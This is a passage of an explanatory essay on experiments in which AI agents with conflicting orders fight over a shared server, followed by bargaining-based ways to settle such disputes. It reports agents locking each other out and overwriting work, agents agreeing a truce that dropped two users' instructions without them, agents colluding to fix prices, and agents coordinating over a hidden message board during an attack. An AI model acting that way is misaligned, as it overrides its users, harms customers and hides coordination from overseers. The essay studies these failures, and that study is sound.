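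Mythos 5 was not always peaceful, despite the figure of 98 per cent. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, an agent first locked the others out and later reversed this, and Anthropic counted the result as a truce. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that is better at carrying out plans isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner. One Mythos Preview agent may also have wanted to avoid an endless fight that would leave the server unusable. In its reasoning, it weighed this against its recognition that a lockout would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues.

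The bargaining model partly supports that reasoning. When any agent can lock out the rest in a moment, whoever acts first wins, so waiting is dangerous. A lockout also stops the damage, and the agent that imposed it can undo it later. But that agent then has a much stronger negotiating position than its rivals, who can't tell at the time whether it intends to let them back in.

The experiment gives little evidence of how often such conflicts occur. Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired it, but the researchers created the conflict themselves, and no finished program could have satisfied all three orders. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that agents in normal use rarely have both contradictory orders and full administrator rights, and compares the set-up to a stress test.

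The agents were also copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. When Anthropic had such agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected together. That similarity may have made the server conflicts worse, since the three copies would use the same tactics. It may also have made the truces easier, since each copy was likely to find another's proposal persuasive. Agents from rival developers might use less similar tactics and find it harder to make peace. It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 made peace because it is more capable in general or because of how Anthropic trained it.

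### Whether a truce serves the users

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict by testing the program in each language and agreeing that the version that performed best would take over. The Rust agent expected Rust to win. In its reasoning, it described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to appear to be choosing a measure because it favoured Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the program, abandoning their users' instructions.

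This was better for the users than four hours of sabotage, and if all three wanted only the fastest program, it may have given them what they wanted. But a user who asks for Go may have other reasons, perhaps that nobody else on the team can read Rust, and a speed test doesn't take those into account. It wasn't a fair lottery either. If Rust had a 90 per cent chance of winning, the other two users had 5 per cent each, whereas drawing lots would have given them 33 per cent each. The commentary on the experiment concludes that although the truce succeeded, the delegation failed, because two of the three users' requirements were dropped in an agreement the users took no part in. Its main objection is that the agents decided what counted as having done the job, when that decision belonged to the users.

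The users could also have found solutions that the agents had no authority to choose. They might have paid for a second server, or discovered that one of the orders was out of date.

An agent that gives way too readily can also harm its principal. In the example with the prize of 100, A can insist on 35 because it would fight if offered less. If B knows that A will never fight and has nobody to appeal to, B can offer A's principal almost nothing. A principal who wants a peaceful agent therefore needs some other protection, such as a human or a court that the agent can turn to.

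When agents settle a conflict by cooperating, they can harm outsiders, such as customers who pay higher prices. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using the public listings.

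Anderson sees the same tension in how developers train agents. He describes how agents at OpenAI coordinated through a hidden message board while attacking the company Hugging Face, and how some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of others helped make them so deferential. Training agents to stick to their own tasks could prevent this, but could also make them more likely to fight over a server. He thinks researchers are far from knowing how to balance the two.

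Asking a human avoids much of this, but it takes time. Suppose an hour's delay does the user 2 units of harm, and destroying a colleague's legitimate work would do 40. The agent should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the other party's work is legitimate. After the agent's own work has disappeared twice for no apparent reason, the chance is surely higher than that.

By this reasoning, an agent should stop and ask when its instructions conflict with somebody else's, and certainly before it removes another agent's access. It should also ask before it agrees to abandon its user's goal, since that can harm the user as much as losing a fight. It need not stop all work while it waits. Each of the three agents could have kept writing its version on its own machine and left the shared server alone until somebody answered. The commentary recommends not leaving this to the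 agents' judgement at all, citing the episodes in which agents fought first and apologised later. It proposes that the surrounding system halt them after repeated overwriting and return the decision to a person.

### Ways to settle, and what each needs

A side payment can settle a dispute over something indivisible. For example, A takes the prize of 100 and pays B between 35 and 65. The agents need something to pay with, permission to spend it, and a way to exchange the payment and the prize at the same moment, since otherwise whoever goes second can cheat. They also need to know who was entitled to what, because paying off an agent whose threat costs 5 to make and brings in 35 will encourage others to make threats.

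Taking turns requires no money, but the agents must be patient, able to switch easily and confident that the other will hand over, as with the room temperature that two agents kept changing. Hourly turns suit a shared machine, but they did not suit the program on Anthropic's server because every turn would have begun with converting it to another language.

Agents can trust each other more easily if they can bind themselves to an agreement. In the example where attacking first wins 80 per cent of the time, each agent gains 15 by breaking an equal split. If each leaves a deposit of 20 with a third party and loses it by attacking, neither has a reason to attack. Agents on a shared computer could instead all give up their administrator rights at once, which would remove the means of attack. Both methods need a third party or a system that none of the agents controls. A deposit also works only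 if others can recognise a breach. The losers of the Mythos 5 contests kept their word without either safeguard, but an agent that expects to lose a contest between strangers may not keep its word.

A penalty works in the same way, except that the agent pays after the offence. If others detect only half of all attacks, the fine in this example has to exceed 30. Like a fine for lying, it fails if the offender has nothing to lose or can return under a new name. Honest agents may also be fined by mistake. If the fine is 30 and others misread one honest act in twenty as an attack, an honest agent pays an average of 1.5 a round. When the victim imposes the penalty, the offender may see it as a fresh attack and retaliate, as in tit for tat. A penalty from an outsider whom both sides accept is less likely to start such an exchange.

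An arbiter can settle the dispute. Since a fight over the prize of 100 wastes 30, the two agents should be willing to pay an arbiter up to 15 each if they expect an equal split. If the arbiter can't enforce its decisions, it has to stay within the bargaining range, because an agent that receives less than 35 would rather fight. An arbiter that can enforce them doesn't have this limit, so its mistakes and loyalties matter much more. An arbiter also has to get the facts from agents that have a reason to misstate them.

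Giving an agent the title of boss achieves little by itself. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a computer game. In some groups, it made one agent the chief executive and instructed the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the results. According to the commentary, the chief executive had no real power. It couldn't cancel work or control a budget, and it had no authoritative task list or channel for referring unclear questions to a human. The groups were badly coordinated rather than in conflict, so this is only indirect evidence about settling conflicts. Still, an arbiter with real control could have prevented the fight over the server by choosing one language before the agents began.

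The best time for agents with different principals to choose such an arbiter is before any dispute, when none of them knows which side it will be on. They can also agree to limit what each can do to the others. Without administrator rights, none of the three copies could have locked the others out. In the bargaining example, limits that raise each agent's loss from a fight from 15 to 30 widen the range for A's share from 35–65 to 20–80, which leaves more room for error. The limits have to apply to both sides. If they raise only A's loss, the range becomes 20–65, and A may have to settle for 20.
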